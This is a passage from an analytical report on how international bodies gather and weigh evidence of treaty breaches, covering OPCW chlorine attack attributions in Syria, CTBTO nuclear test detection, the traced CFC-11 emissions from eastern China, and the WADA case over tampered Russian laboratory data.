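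A cylinder from an earlier attack would also have had genuine chlorine damage, so the team used the colour of the brass valve to estimate roughly how long ago the damage had occurred. A similar valve at Saraqib was red-brown less than 12 hours after the attack there, but a photograph taken 14 days later showed visible corrosion. The brass at Kafr Zeita still looked fresh, and the team knew of no recent chlorine attack nearby that could have supplied a used cylinder. This method is crude because it relies on two photographs of one other valve, but it doesn't need to be precise if there had been no such attack for months.

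The investigators concluded that only the use of chlorine as a weapon could explain the chemical pattern. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because somebody could have left much the same traces by carrying a full cylinder to the caves and breaking it open there. The dent is the evidence against that possibility.

#### What the dent could exclude

The head of the cylinder bulges in a way that an expert on impacts could reproduce only with a hard, nose-first landing. In simulations, it had to hit rocky ground at 120 metres per second, within 20 degrees of perpendicular to the surface. A simple calculation shows why nobody could have thrown it from the edge of the valley. Without air resistance, a falling object reaches a speed of

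speed = √(2 × 9.8 × height)

The valley is at most 30 metres deep, so a cylinder falling that distance would reach only about 24 metres per second. To reach 120 metres per second, it would have to fall about 735 metres, or somewhat more allowing for air resistance.

A separate expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops, varying the height and speed of the aircraft. A drop from a nearly stationary helicopter above 800 metres, or from a fast one above 550 metres, would match the damage. A drop from an aeroplane flying at 110 metres per second and no higher than 150 metres would also match, but only on one flight path, which none of the witnesses described. Twenty people said they had seen or heard a helicopter.

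The team also ruled out a gun or rocket, because the cylinder had no rocket motor and was far too wide for any artillery known in the war. Metal scraps near the point of impact came from a cradle with stabilising fins, a design that nobody had recorded before and that Syrian forces later used repeatedly. Anyone staging an attack to frame the government would probably have copied a weapon already associated with it.

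#### Whose helicopter it was

The evidence is weaker from this point on. The team identified the helicopter as an Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport, and examined 13 airbases within its range. Rebels held six of them but flew no manned aircraft. Of the other seven, the team excluded Aleppo airport as unsuitable, and satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at four. Witnesses, including at least five lookouts who warned people about aircraft, indicated that the helicopter came from Hama.

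In September 2025 Syria's new government handed over flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, which show no matching take-off. Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the log would fit Syrian secrecy practices. That is plausible, but it means almost nothing in the log could have shown that the attack was not flown from Hama. The team also had recordings, supposedly of the pilot talking to Hama's control tower, but could not authenticate them.

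Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria, and the two countries' air forces shared control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita. The team attributed the flight to Syria partly because it found no sign of Russian involvement. It also relied on evidence that the Syrian air force had lent helicopters at Hama to the Tiger Forces, an army unit fighting nearby. In addition, it considered three later chlorine attacks, in 2017 and 2018, that it had already attributed to that unit. The team could not establish who gave the order.

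The team applied the same standard, reasonable grounds, to all its findings, but the finding that a helicopter dropped chlorine is more certain than the finding that it took off from Hama. A court that required fully conclusive evidence might accept the first but want much more evidence for the second.

### The dispute over Douma

The attack on Douma, a besieged town near Damascus, killed at least 43 people on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had reached the site. The OPCW's own inspectors disagreed about whether a cylinder at the site had fallen there or somebody had placed it.

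In March 2019 the Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used. It had examined two cylinders, one lying over a hole in a roof and the other on a bed. Two months later a paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, was leaked. He thought it more likely that both cylinders had been placed by hand. WikiLeaks then published a 2018 email in which another inspector complained that a redrafted report had overstated the evidence for chlorine.

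Fernando Arias, then Director-General, answered in February 2020 with the results of an inquiry into the leaks. According to the inquiry, Henderson had not been a member of the Mission, and the other inspector had left the OPCW about six months before the final report. Both therefore missed much of the later evidence. Arias stood by the Mission's conclusion, which drew on three outside engineering studies. The IIT modelled the impacts again for its 2023 report and found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

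This answers the engineering objection better than it answers the complaint about drafting. The inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality, and the OPCW never held the open scientific discussion that its critics wanted. The OPCW also said that Henderson's paper went into attribution, which was outside the Mission's mandate. That defence was awkward because the Mission's own report had analysed how the cylinders landed. An organisation that asks governments to trust its evidence should not wait for a leak before publishing a serious dissent by its own staff, along with its reply.

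### What came to light after Assad fell

When Assad fled in December 2024, the OPCW (2024) could say that all the chemical weapons Syria had declared were gone, but not that the declaration was complete. The new government began opening sites and archives in March 2025, giving investigators a rare chance to check old findings against them.

In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared sites on the northern coast and in central Syria. They found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. By then the government had handed over more than 60,000 pages (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency reported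 that the total had reached about 100,000 documents by October (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

The discoveries clearly confirm one earlier finding, that Syria's declaration could not be treated as accurate and complete. OPCW staff had told member states this since 2014, and Assad's government had disputed it. In June 2026 the new government amended the declaration to add munitions, facilities and storage sites.

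The rockets found in a Syrian arsenal also support, less directly, the accusation that Assad's forces fired the rockets at Ghouta. They show that the government had the weapon, but not who fired it that night. The UN team that investigated in 2013 had no mandate to say who was responsible. For the sarin attacks on Ltamenah, comparing the newly found bombs with the fragments from the attack sites might be a useful test.

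The discoveries settle much less about the chlorine cases. A hidden stock of bombs does not show who dropped an industrial cylinder on Kafr Zeita or Douma, and the Hama flight log did not help. Medical workers from Douma have told the news agency AFP that Assad's officials coerced them into denying the attack. Their account undermines some of the testimony that the attack was staged, but it does not identify the helicopter. The finding against Islamic State at Marea does not depend on the government's archives.

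The new evidence comes partly from a government that fought Assad and has a strong motive to blame him. Some of it has already gone missing, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites after December 2024. In October 2025, the OPCW's Executive Council stressed the importance of avoiding actions that could impede the search (OPCW, 2025). The war with Iran forced the inspectors to leave Syria for several weeks in March 2026.

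#### What twelve years of inspection had missed

Inspectors had known that something was missing, but not where it was. Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme, and it had visited more than 20 locations by May 2026. Its staff had resolved seven of the 26 problems they had raised with the declaration since 2014.

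Inspections in Syria led to the removal of 1,308 tonnes of chemicals during the war and verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But they worked best on what the government chose to declare. Assad's forces kept enough sarin, or the means to make it, to attack Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

The Convention provides a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection". Any member may demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member used this against Assad's Syria, so inspectors were left to argue over paperwork with the officials who were hiding the weapons. Governments may have doubted that inspectors could safely reach a suspected site, or feared that finding nothing there would appear to clear Syria.

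Some questions may never be answered. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would be possible.

### How Syria lost its vote and got it back

The IIT's first report led to the OPCW's main penalty. In July 2020 the Executive Council reasoned that if Syria had used sarin at Ltamenah in 2017, it could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons in 2014. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the open questions about its first declaration. The decision passed by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions. It needed 28 votes, two thirds of all Council members.

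Syria did none of the three. In April 2021 the Conference voted by 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. No member had received such a penalty before (Newsday, 2026). Syria remained bound by the Convention and could still attend meetings and submit documents.

Reuters (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic", which seems right. Assad's government did not complete the three measures, and Syria began cooperating only after that government fell. By suspending Syria, a majority of governments publicly backed the investigators, but there is little sign that this changed Syrian behaviour.

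The Conference originally made the return of Syria's rights conditional on completion of all three measures. In November 2025, it relaxed that condition in the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which allowed the Executive Council to act on "any progress made". By late May 2026, the new government had completed none of the measures.

The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, after Qatar and 66 other states proposed it. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 problems were still open ten days earlier. The Council had therefore waived the original condition, although Syria had made real progress by opening its sites and amending its declaration. The same day, the Council also approved arrangements to verify two storage sites and a plan to destroy munitions at one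 of them.

The waiver was a reasonable choice. Syria must still do everything that Assad's government failed to do, since a change of government does not cancel a treaty obligation. But the penalty hadn't changed Assad's behavior and was unlikely to give the OPCW much leverage over a government that was already cooperating, and the OPCW might have lost some goodwill by keeping it. The risk is that another state will promise progress and cite the decision to ask for the same treatment, even though the Conference declared that it set no precedent.

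By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*). The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The restoration of Syria's rights does not affect the criminal responsibility of those who ordered or carried out the attacks.

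## What remote measurement can prove, from nuclear tests to CFC-11

Assad's government kept investigators out of Kafr Zeita and, after one visit, out of Dair Alzour. Under two other treaties, scientists can gather evidence without permission to enter a country, because vibrations in rock and gas carried by the wind cross borders. One treaty bans nuclear test explosions, and the other phases out gases that damage the ozone layer.

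### Listening for a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, runs a worldwide network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. By June 2025 the CTBTO (2025) had certified 292 of the stations.

CTBTO sensors detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared. Radioactive gas from the test of 12 February 2013 later reached the network.

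| Stations | Planned number | What they pick up | What they established in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground | An explosion, with its time, place and approximate size |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the air | Two stations picked it up, which supported the seismic result |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | Little, since the explosion was inside a mountain |
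| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also equipped for gases such as xenon | Radioactivity in the air | A nuclear reaction had probably taken place |

Seismic waves reach nearby stations before distant ones, so analysts can use the arrival times to work out where the waves started. They can also usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which produces relatively more sideways shaking.

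The size of the explosion is harder to determine. One common formula for explosions in hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The CTBTO measured a magnitude of 4.9, which gives a yield of 4 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured 5.1, which gives more than 7 kilotons. The difference of 0.2 in magnitude nearly doubles the estimated yield, and the type of rock and the depth of the explosion add further uncertainty.

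Seismometers also can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from an equally large chemical one. Nobody seriously thought that North Korea had buried thousands of tonnes of conventional explosives, but physical proof didn't come until 55 days after the test, when a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km away, detected two forms of radioactive xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in the rock.

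One of the two forms of xenon loses half its radioactivity in about five days and the other in about twelve, so the ratio between them shows roughly when they formed. The ratio measured at Takasaki was consistent with a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, and weather models showed that the air could have come from the test site. Reactors also emit xenon, so the gas alone would have been weak evidence. It was also detected too late to show whether the bomb contained plutonium or uranium. After North Korea's 2009 test, the network detected no such gas.

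None of these instruments identified which state was responsible. North Korea's responsibility was obvious because the explosion took place at its government's test site, and North Korea announced the test itself. An explosion at sea would be much harder to attribute. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean south of Africa. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, but a White House panel doubted that the flash was nuclear, and no international body has named a culprit.

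Remote measurement is also weak at identifying very small explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at Lop Nor in June 2020. The CTBTO replied that its sensors had recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far below the equivalent of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which its network can reliably identify a nuclear test. It could not determine their cause from those data alone, so it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, which China denied.

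### Who judges the data

An international data centre in Vienna processes the recordings and sends the results to governments. It can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to the member states. This protects the staff from the kind of dispute the OPCW had over naming Syria. But a country with few seismologists may come to rely on an ally's reading of the data.

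If the data look suspicious, a member may ask for an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members, or 59 per cent, would have to vote for it, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting against. The June 2025 finding against Iran, which 54 per cent of the IAEA's Board backed, would not have met that threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention favours the accuser much more, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

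No such vote can take place yet, because the treaty is not in force. It has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, but all 44 states that the treaty lists must ratify it first. Nine of those ratifications are missing: the United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran, Egypt and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The CTBTO (2026) still calls entry into force a central priority.

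The network operates anyway, since the signatories pay for it and use the data. They have also rehearsed inspections, including a full-scale exercise in Jordan in 2014. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who watched the exercise, said in Inter Press Service's *CTBTO’s Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) that monitoring had far exceeded the original expectations. His judgement of the technology is fair, but the exercise had a willing host, so it is little evidence of whether inspectors could get into a country that did not want them there.

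Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose adapting the design for AI, with continuous monitoring of, for example, power grids and chip exports, and on-site inspections as a backstop. An anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments rarely accuse a state that has a powerful patron. The case of Syria, where nobody requested a challenge inspection, supports that reasoning. But an automatic trigger would probably produce many false alarms, because data centres mostly do lawful work, whereas no everyday activity is equivalent to a nuclear explosion. The drafters would also have to persuade governments to give up the decision to inspect, which they kept for themselves in the test-ban treaty.

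### A banned gas that declined too slowly

CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam, but under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak it, so its presence in the air doesn't prove that anyone is still making it. Scientists instead had to look for a change in the trend of its concentration.

They can estimate worldwide emissions with a simple balance:

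emissions = amount destroyed each year − yearly fall in the amount in the air

Around 2007 the atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys about one part in 57.5 each year, which was then about 104,000 tonnes. The amount in the air was falling by only about 51,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have been adding about 53,000 tonnes a year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used a fuller model to estimate emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002 to 2012. After 2012, the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half. Using a simple model, they estimated the increase in emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

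The balance has a weak point, because the decline would also slow if the atmosphere were destroying less of the gas. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models and found that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50 per cent, as expected if emissions in the north had risen.

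Leaks from old foam were an unlikely explanation, since the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. The scientists concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. After 2012, CFC-11 levels in air samples from Hawaii began to rise and fall with industrial gases from eastern Asia, which suggested that the CFC-11 came from that region too. But the Protocol's scientific panel still did not name a country when it reported in November 2018, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

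### Working back from the wind to the source

Readings from two stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the search. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used these readings in an atmospheric inversion, which starts with the measurements and works out the emissions that would produce them.

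The researchers first subtract the background level, which they get from clean air. They then use weather records to trace where the air had been before it reached the station. From this they calculate each area's sensitivity, which is how much one unit of emissions there would raise the reading. Finally, they search for the set of emissions that best fits all the readings.

In an invented example, a station measures air from two provinces, A and B. On Monday the wind crosses mainly A, and on Tuesday mainly B:

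Monday: 0.4A + 0.1B = 9

Tuesday: 0.1A + 0.4B = 6

The only solution is A = 20 and B = 10. If the wind had crossed both provinces equally on both days, the readings would have given only their combined emissions. For the same reason, a real inversion estimates a region's total better than a single province's share, and it can't identify one factory among many.

A real inversion also covers many more areas than the readings can tell apart. Researchers therefore start with a rough guess at the emissions and adjust it to fit the data. If the data are sparse, the answer stays close to the guess. To check that the result did not depend on one method, the scientists ran four versions, based on two models of air movement.

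Researchers found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes. If the errors follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce an increase this large about one time in a hundred. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

Rigby and colleagues attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China. That range is less precise than it looks. Dividing 7,000 by 13,000 gives 54 per cent, but if the errors in the two figures are independent, the uncertainty is about 31 percentage points either way. The estimate is also a lower bound. The two stations could not detect emissions from western China or most of the rest of the world, and nobody has located the sources of the remainder.

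### From a region to a factory

The atmospheric data could not have shown which industry was responsible for the emissions, but people on the ground found the users of the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* cites the campaign group's 2018 investigation, which documented widespread illegal use by foam makers, mostly in the areas that the inversion later identified. New York Times reporters found much the same.

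The Environmental Investigation Agency reported in July 2018 that China had promised to cooperate but was not convinced at first that anyone was making or using CFC-11 illegally. China's own inspectors soon found cases. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) describes three illegal plants, one behind a seafood workshop. Officials inspected 1,172 businesses in 2018 and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, about $200,000. They also put supervisors in all 16 factories that generate carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product.

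The material found in the raids accounts for only a small part of the emissions. Inspectors found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three plants, along with 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, enough to make roughly 220 more tonnes of CFC-11. Together, the two amounts of CFC-11 equal less than 4 per cent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. The plants may have produced far more before the raids, but one had no production records. Either inspectors missed most of the producers or many had already stopped.

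Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. UNEP reports that the episode did not substantially affect the recovery of the ozone layer. The new foam will keep leaking for decades, though, and estimates of how much CFC-11 it added to the world's stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

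Exposure and enforcement probably explain much of the improvement. However, emissions of carbon tetrachloride from eastern China fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018, so some of the improvement may have begun before the first study came out in May 2018. The carbon tetrachloride emissions are also good evidence that factories in the region were making CFC-11, not just using it.

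None of these measurements shows what the Chinese government knew. The readings at Gosan would have been the same whether local officials protected the plants or had no idea what was happening behind the seafood workshop. To decide whether China had failed in a duty of due diligence, a court would need inspection records, messages or witnesses.

### A committee that fixes problems first

The Montreal Protocol largely avoids that question, much as nuclear safeguards do. It requires each member state to keep its total production within a limit, regardless of who the producers are. For CFC-11 the limit was essentially zero.

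The Implementation Committee, which has ten member states, examines such cases. Governments adopted the current procedure in 1992 to help parties reach full compliance, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A case starts when one party complains about another, the treaty's secretariat notices a problem, or a party reports its own difficulties. The Committee asks the government for an explanation and usually agrees on a plan with it that includes yearly targets. The Meeting of the Parties, which includes all parties to the treaty, makes the formal finding.

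A party that fails to comply is offered help first. A special fund pays for factories in developing countries to switch to other chemicals. If the party still fails, the Meeting can issue a caution or suspend some of its rights under the treaty, including access to the fund. Researchers have compared cooperative and punitive procedures across many treaties, but CFC-11 shows a more basic difficulty in getting a case to the Committee at all.

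A formal finding usually starts from a country's own figures. In 2025, for example, the Committee recommended a decision that North Korea's data for 2023 and 2024 had placed it in non-compliance over HCFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs in many uses. The UNEP text also urges North Korea to report progress on its existing plan. China, however, reported almost no CFC-11 production, so its figures revealed no breach.

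Atmospheric data only partly fill that gap, because they measure emissions and the limit applies to production. Most of the gas stays in the foam for years, so estimates of unreported production worldwide ranged widely, from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. This uncertainty matters less when the limit is zero, because any unauthorised production exceeds it. However, production at the plants China raided might not have counted towards the limit, because the Protocol's formula subtracts whatever a country destroys by approved methods, and China said it had destroyed the CFC-11 it seized.

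The parties did not name a violator. UNEP's *Decision XXXI/3* (2019) asked "any party that becomes aware" of CFC-11 emissions showing that it had exceeded its limit to explain the circumstances, and reminded governments to correct their reports if new data emerged. It made no finding against China, and no later meeting appears to have made one. Any government could have filed a complaint, but none seems to have done so.

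This worked well as a way of stopping the emissions. A formal accusation might have made China more defensive, and the parties had little reason to risk that while Chinese inspectors were closing plants. But it weakened accountability. North Korea was found in non-compliance after reporting figures above its limit, while China, which had large unreported production, was not. A government deciding whether to report honestly might conclude that hiding production is safer.

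The parties have discussed reforms since 2020. Their decisions have so far dealt mainly with exchanging information on illegal trade and filling gaps in atmospheric monitoring, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). More monitoring stations would help locate the next plume. But the briefing notes that nobody independently checks whether a country's import and export licensing system meets the treaty's requirements.

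## Evidence from insiders and the accused in the Russian doping cases

Air samples exposed CFC-11 production missing from China's own figures, but investigators have no comparable way to check a country's drug tests from outside. If the state that runs the tests wants to hide the results, investigators need an insider or the state's own records. The investigators of Russian doping had both, and much of the dispute was about how far to trust them.

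### Who tests, who investigates and who decides

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, writes the World Anti-Doping Code and the list of banned drugs, and investigates suspected breaches of the system. It is a private foundation under Swiss law, but governments and the Olympic movement each pay half of its budget and hold an equal number of seats on its board. National agencies, such as Russia's RUSADA, test athletes in their own countries and decide many of the resulting cases. WADA can appeal their decisions to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a tribunal in Lausanne.

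The system is based on contracts. Sports federations, Olympic committees and national agencies sign the Code, but governments do not, so WADA can't penalise a government directly. It can instead seek a ruling that obliges the other signatories to keep a country's flag and officials away from their events.

### The laboratory director's account

In December 2014 a German television documentary described organised doping in Russian athletics, drawing largely on the accounts of a Russian runner and her husband, a former RUSADA employee. A WADA commission confirmed widespread cheating in November 2015, and WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant. In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, who had directed the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, told the New York Times that he had helped run a state-sponsored scheme.

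Rodchenkov knew a great deal, but he was an accomplice, and the Russian side later claimed he had extorted money from athletes. WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to test his allegations. According to *The Independent Person Reports* (2018), McLaren had 57 days for his first report and used interviews, thousands of documents, hard drives, sample bottles and urine.

McLaren found that the Moscow laboratory had made positive tests disappear. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) sets out the routine:

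1. The laboratory screened a sample and found signs of a banned drug.
2. A go-between used the bottle number to get the athlete's name from RUSADA.
3. The deputy sports minister ordered the laboratory to "save" the athlete or to "quarantine" the sample.
4. If the order was "save", the laboratory stopped its analysis, reported a negative result to WADA and falsified its own database.

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the conspirators passed urine sample bottles at night through a hole in the wall of the secure area to a room next door, where others replaced the contents with clean urine.

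This part of the story depended on whether anyone could open the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. McLaren relied on forensic work partly because of the "level of fear among direct witnesses", according to Cyclingnews' *Codename Duchess*, and hired a British expert on firearms and tool marks. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* quotes a forensic report on the method, which was to slide thin strips of metal or plastic under the lid, lift a metal ring and turn.

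That proved only that a swap was possible. The urine was better evidence that swaps had happened. Samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA, and the conspirators had added salt, water or instant coffee to some clean urine to make it match the original readings.

McLaren's second report, in December 2016, implicated about 1,000 athletes, but he had no authority to bring cases against any of them, as the International Olympic Committee (IOC) noted in its response. Other bodies had to use his account of the doping system to build charges against individuals.

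### Why CAS cleared 28 athletes

The IOC disqualified dozens of Russians from the Sochi Games and banned them from the Olympics for life. Thirty-nine appealed, and CAS ruled on 1 February 2018. It cleared 28 and restored their results. It confirmed violations by the other 11 but reduced their life bans to exclusion from that month's Winter Games.

The panels applied the usual anti-doping standard, comfortable satisfaction. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) explained that the IOC had to show that each athlete had personally and knowingly taken part in a sample-swapping scheme, not just that the scheme existed.

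Two cases show how much evidence the panel required. The samples of Aleksandr Zubkov, a bobsledder, contained more salt than a human body can produce, and DNA tests confirmed that the urine was his. Someone had therefore stored his clean urine before the Games, and he must have supplied it. He offered no plausible explanation, and the panel inferred that he had known what the urine was for. In the case of Alexander Legkov, a cross-country skier, the panel had only circumstantial evidence, which it thought too weak to make up for the lack of direct evidence.

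According to RTÉ, the IOC complained that the panels had not taken the proven existence of the system into account. The frustration is understandable, since the organisers of a cover-up destroy the evidence that would identify who benefited. But the panels were right to require more than proof that the system existed. Suppose investigators knew that 30 of 39 people on a list had cheated, but not which ones. Each would be 77 per cent likely to be guilty, well above the balance of probabilities, yet banning all of them would punish nine innocent people.

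The rulings did not establish that the 28 athletes were innocent either. The IOC lacked evidence specific to each athlete, much of which was on the Moscow laboratory's computers.

### A database with a second copy

Russia had refused to hand over the laboratory's data, saying its Investigative Committee, a police agency under the president's control, had sealed the premises for a criminal case. But in October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database covering January 2012 to August 2015. The copy included suspicious initial results that the laboratory had never followed up or reported.

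WADA wanted the original data to confirm these cases. In September 2018 it reinstated RUSADA on condition that RUSADA and the sports ministry provide the authentic data by the end of the year. Russia missed the deadline, but in January 2019 a WADA team copied more than 23 terabytes of data in Moscow. WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne then found that someone had altered the data before the team arrived and during its visit.

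RUSADA did not dispute what the laboratory's system administrator had done to the computers, only why he had done it. The award examines his explanations in detail.

| What the administrator did | The explanation | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the system's clock back to 2015 before changing files | The system was unstable | A report by the security firm Kaspersky, which RUSADA itself had filed, found no sign of instability |
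| Deleted at least 450 backups | He needed disk space | About 93 per cent of the disk was free |
| Deleted nearly 20,000 files and folders in early January | It was routine maintenance | There was no sign of similar deletions in earlier Januaries |
| Removed commands from the logs | He wanted to avoid confusion and accidental repeats | Nobody told WADA, although letters had stressed the need to preserve evidence |

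He also mistakenly swapped the day and month when he tried to return the clock to 8 January 2019, setting it to 1 August.

The administrator gave a written statement but did not appear at the hearing. RUSADA said he had severe pneumonia but gave no medical evidence. The panel put very little weight on his statement. Courts sometimes go further and infer that a party is hiding something damaging.

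#### The planted messages

The most serious changes were to messages between laboratory staff. In August 2019 Russian experts pointed WADA to messages in which Rodchenkov and a colleague, Timofey Sobolevsky, appeared to be planning to extort money from athletes. Investigators compared the Moscow database with the whistleblower's copy and found three messages with different contents, ten that appeared only in the Moscow version, and 25 that appeared only in the whistleblower's.

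One of the three is from 2 July 2013. In the whistleblower's copy, another employee tells Sobolevsky that "we will soon be giving it". In the Moscow version, Sobolevsky writes to Rodchenkov about making samples look dirty and collecting bonuses from athletes.

RUSADA's forensic expert objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. The objection was reasonable because WADA had withheld two of the copy's files to protect the source. If the whistleblower had forged the copy, a mismatch with Moscow's data would not prove that Moscow had altered anything.

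The investigators answered with evidence from the Moscow disks themselves. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents in place until the computer writes over them, and specialists can search the disk for the remains, a technique called carving. They found four things:

- A deleted log still held the original wording of the three messages, and it matched the whistleblower's copy.
- The identification numbers of the altered messages were out of date order, which was true of no other messages.
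- Where a replacement was too long for the original space, the database had split it between two places on the disk. No other message was split.
- Timestamps showed that somebody had made the changes between 25 November 2018 and 10 January 2019, when the Investigative Committee controlled the laboratory.

The panel first used only the Moscow evidence to find that somebody had altered the three messages. Since that evidence agreed with the whistleblower's copy, the panel then relied on the copy for the other 35. This is a sound way to use an insider's material that nobody can fully authenticate. The same method might work with AI companies' logs, if someone had made an earlier copy.

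WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert how the messages could have got into the deleted space in Moscow if the older copy was a forgery. The expert suggested that the whistleblower might have put them there. Nobody in the case had claimed this, and the expert had no other explanation.

Investigators also found changes to test results by comparing two recovered backups, from 6 and 9 January 2019. Between those dates, somebody had lowered one athlete's testosterone ratio to an unsuspicious level and deleted another's positive result for furosemide, a banned diuretic. In October 2019 the sports ministry supplied more data to support its experts' account, but WADA's experts concluded that somebody had altered that data too, only days earlier.

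### A penalty for an agency that had not tampered

Nobody identified the people who ordered the changes. The panel wrote that the changes were made "apparently by or at the request of the Russian authorities", citing the Investigative Committee's control of the building. WADA did not accuse RUSADA of any part in the tampering, and everyone agreed that RUSADA had no control over the data.

RUSADA was still liable, because the rules impose strict liability, so a national agency that fails to meet an obligation can't excuse itself by blaming its government. The panel reasoned that the system would otherwise be "toothless", since any government could interfere without consequences. Making a sports body answer for its state is harder to justify than making a state answer for private firms on its territory, as nuclear safeguards do, because RUSADA could not give orders to the police. The best defence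 of holding it liable is that RUSADA had accepted the condition, and that WADA had no contract with anyone more powerful in Russia.

The case covered only the false data. WADA (2021) explained in a legal note that it could not seek penalties for the original doping scheme because the rules allowing them took effect only in April 2018. The standard of proof was lower than in the athletes' cases. WADA needed only to show on the balance of probabilities that RUSADA was non-compliant, though the panel said the evidence would also have met a stricter test under Swiss law.

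WADA asked for four years of restrictions, and in December 2020 the panel imposed two. For that period it barred Russia's flag and senior officials from the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships. Russians could still compete as neutrals, with limited use of the national colours and the country's name.

The panel gave three reasons for the shorter term: the standard penalties in the rules were one year or the next edition of an event, WADA had meant to cover only one Summer and one Winter Games, and the restrictions had to be proportionate when taken together. For similar reasons, it left out the Youth Olympics, whose competitors were very unlikely to have been involved in the scheme.

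WADA complained that the panel had not fully explained its leniency. The complaint is fair, because the award lists these considerations without showing how they led to a two-year period. But the cut mattered less than it sounds, because the Tokyo Games of 2021 and the Beijing Winter Games of 2022 both fell within the two years that remained. Russia mainly gained two more years of world championships. RUSADA (2021) called the panel's assessment of the facts flawed and one-sided, but did not appeal.

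### The 23 Chinese swimmers

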